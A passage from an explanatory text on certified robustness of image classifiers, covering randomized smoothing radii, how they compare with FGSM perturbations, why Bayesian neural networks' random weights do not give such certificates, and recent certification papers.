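With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

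The system can't know p exactly, so it computes a lower confidence limit from a sample of noisy copies. That limits the radius even if every copy gets the same class. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radii are:

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. At the confidence level used, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average. The guarantee covers a vote over unlimited copies, so a deployed system that votes over only a few can still misclassify a certified image by chance.

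These radii are Euclidean, so they give much weaker guarantees against FGSM, which can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A certified radius of 0.58 guarantees protection only against per-pixel changes of up to about 2.7/255. The prediction may well stay the same under larger changes, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

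Random weights don't provide the same guarantee. In smoothing, the noise blurs the difference between the original and altered inputs before the network processes them. With random weights, each sampled network receives the attacker's exact input, and all of them may respond to the change in the same way. A BNN can still have a smoothing certificate if the system also adds noise to its inputs. The system would draw new weights for each noisy copy, and p would be the probability of class A over both kinds of randomness.

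### Certification since 2025

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* uses deterministic networks to certify variational autoencoders, which are stochastic networks that compress an input into a random code and reconstruct the input from it. Its training method relies on the structure of these autoencoders, so it does not transfer directly to a classifier with random weights. The paper also notes that statistical confidence bounds on the robustness of BNNs date back to 2019.

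*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual loss with an adversarial one when forming the posterior, then bounds the model's average loss on new data, both with and without an attack. The bound doesn't guarantee that any particular input is safe. The model is also linear, so the result leaves open how to get useful guarantees for the deep BNNs that FGSM evaluations usually test.
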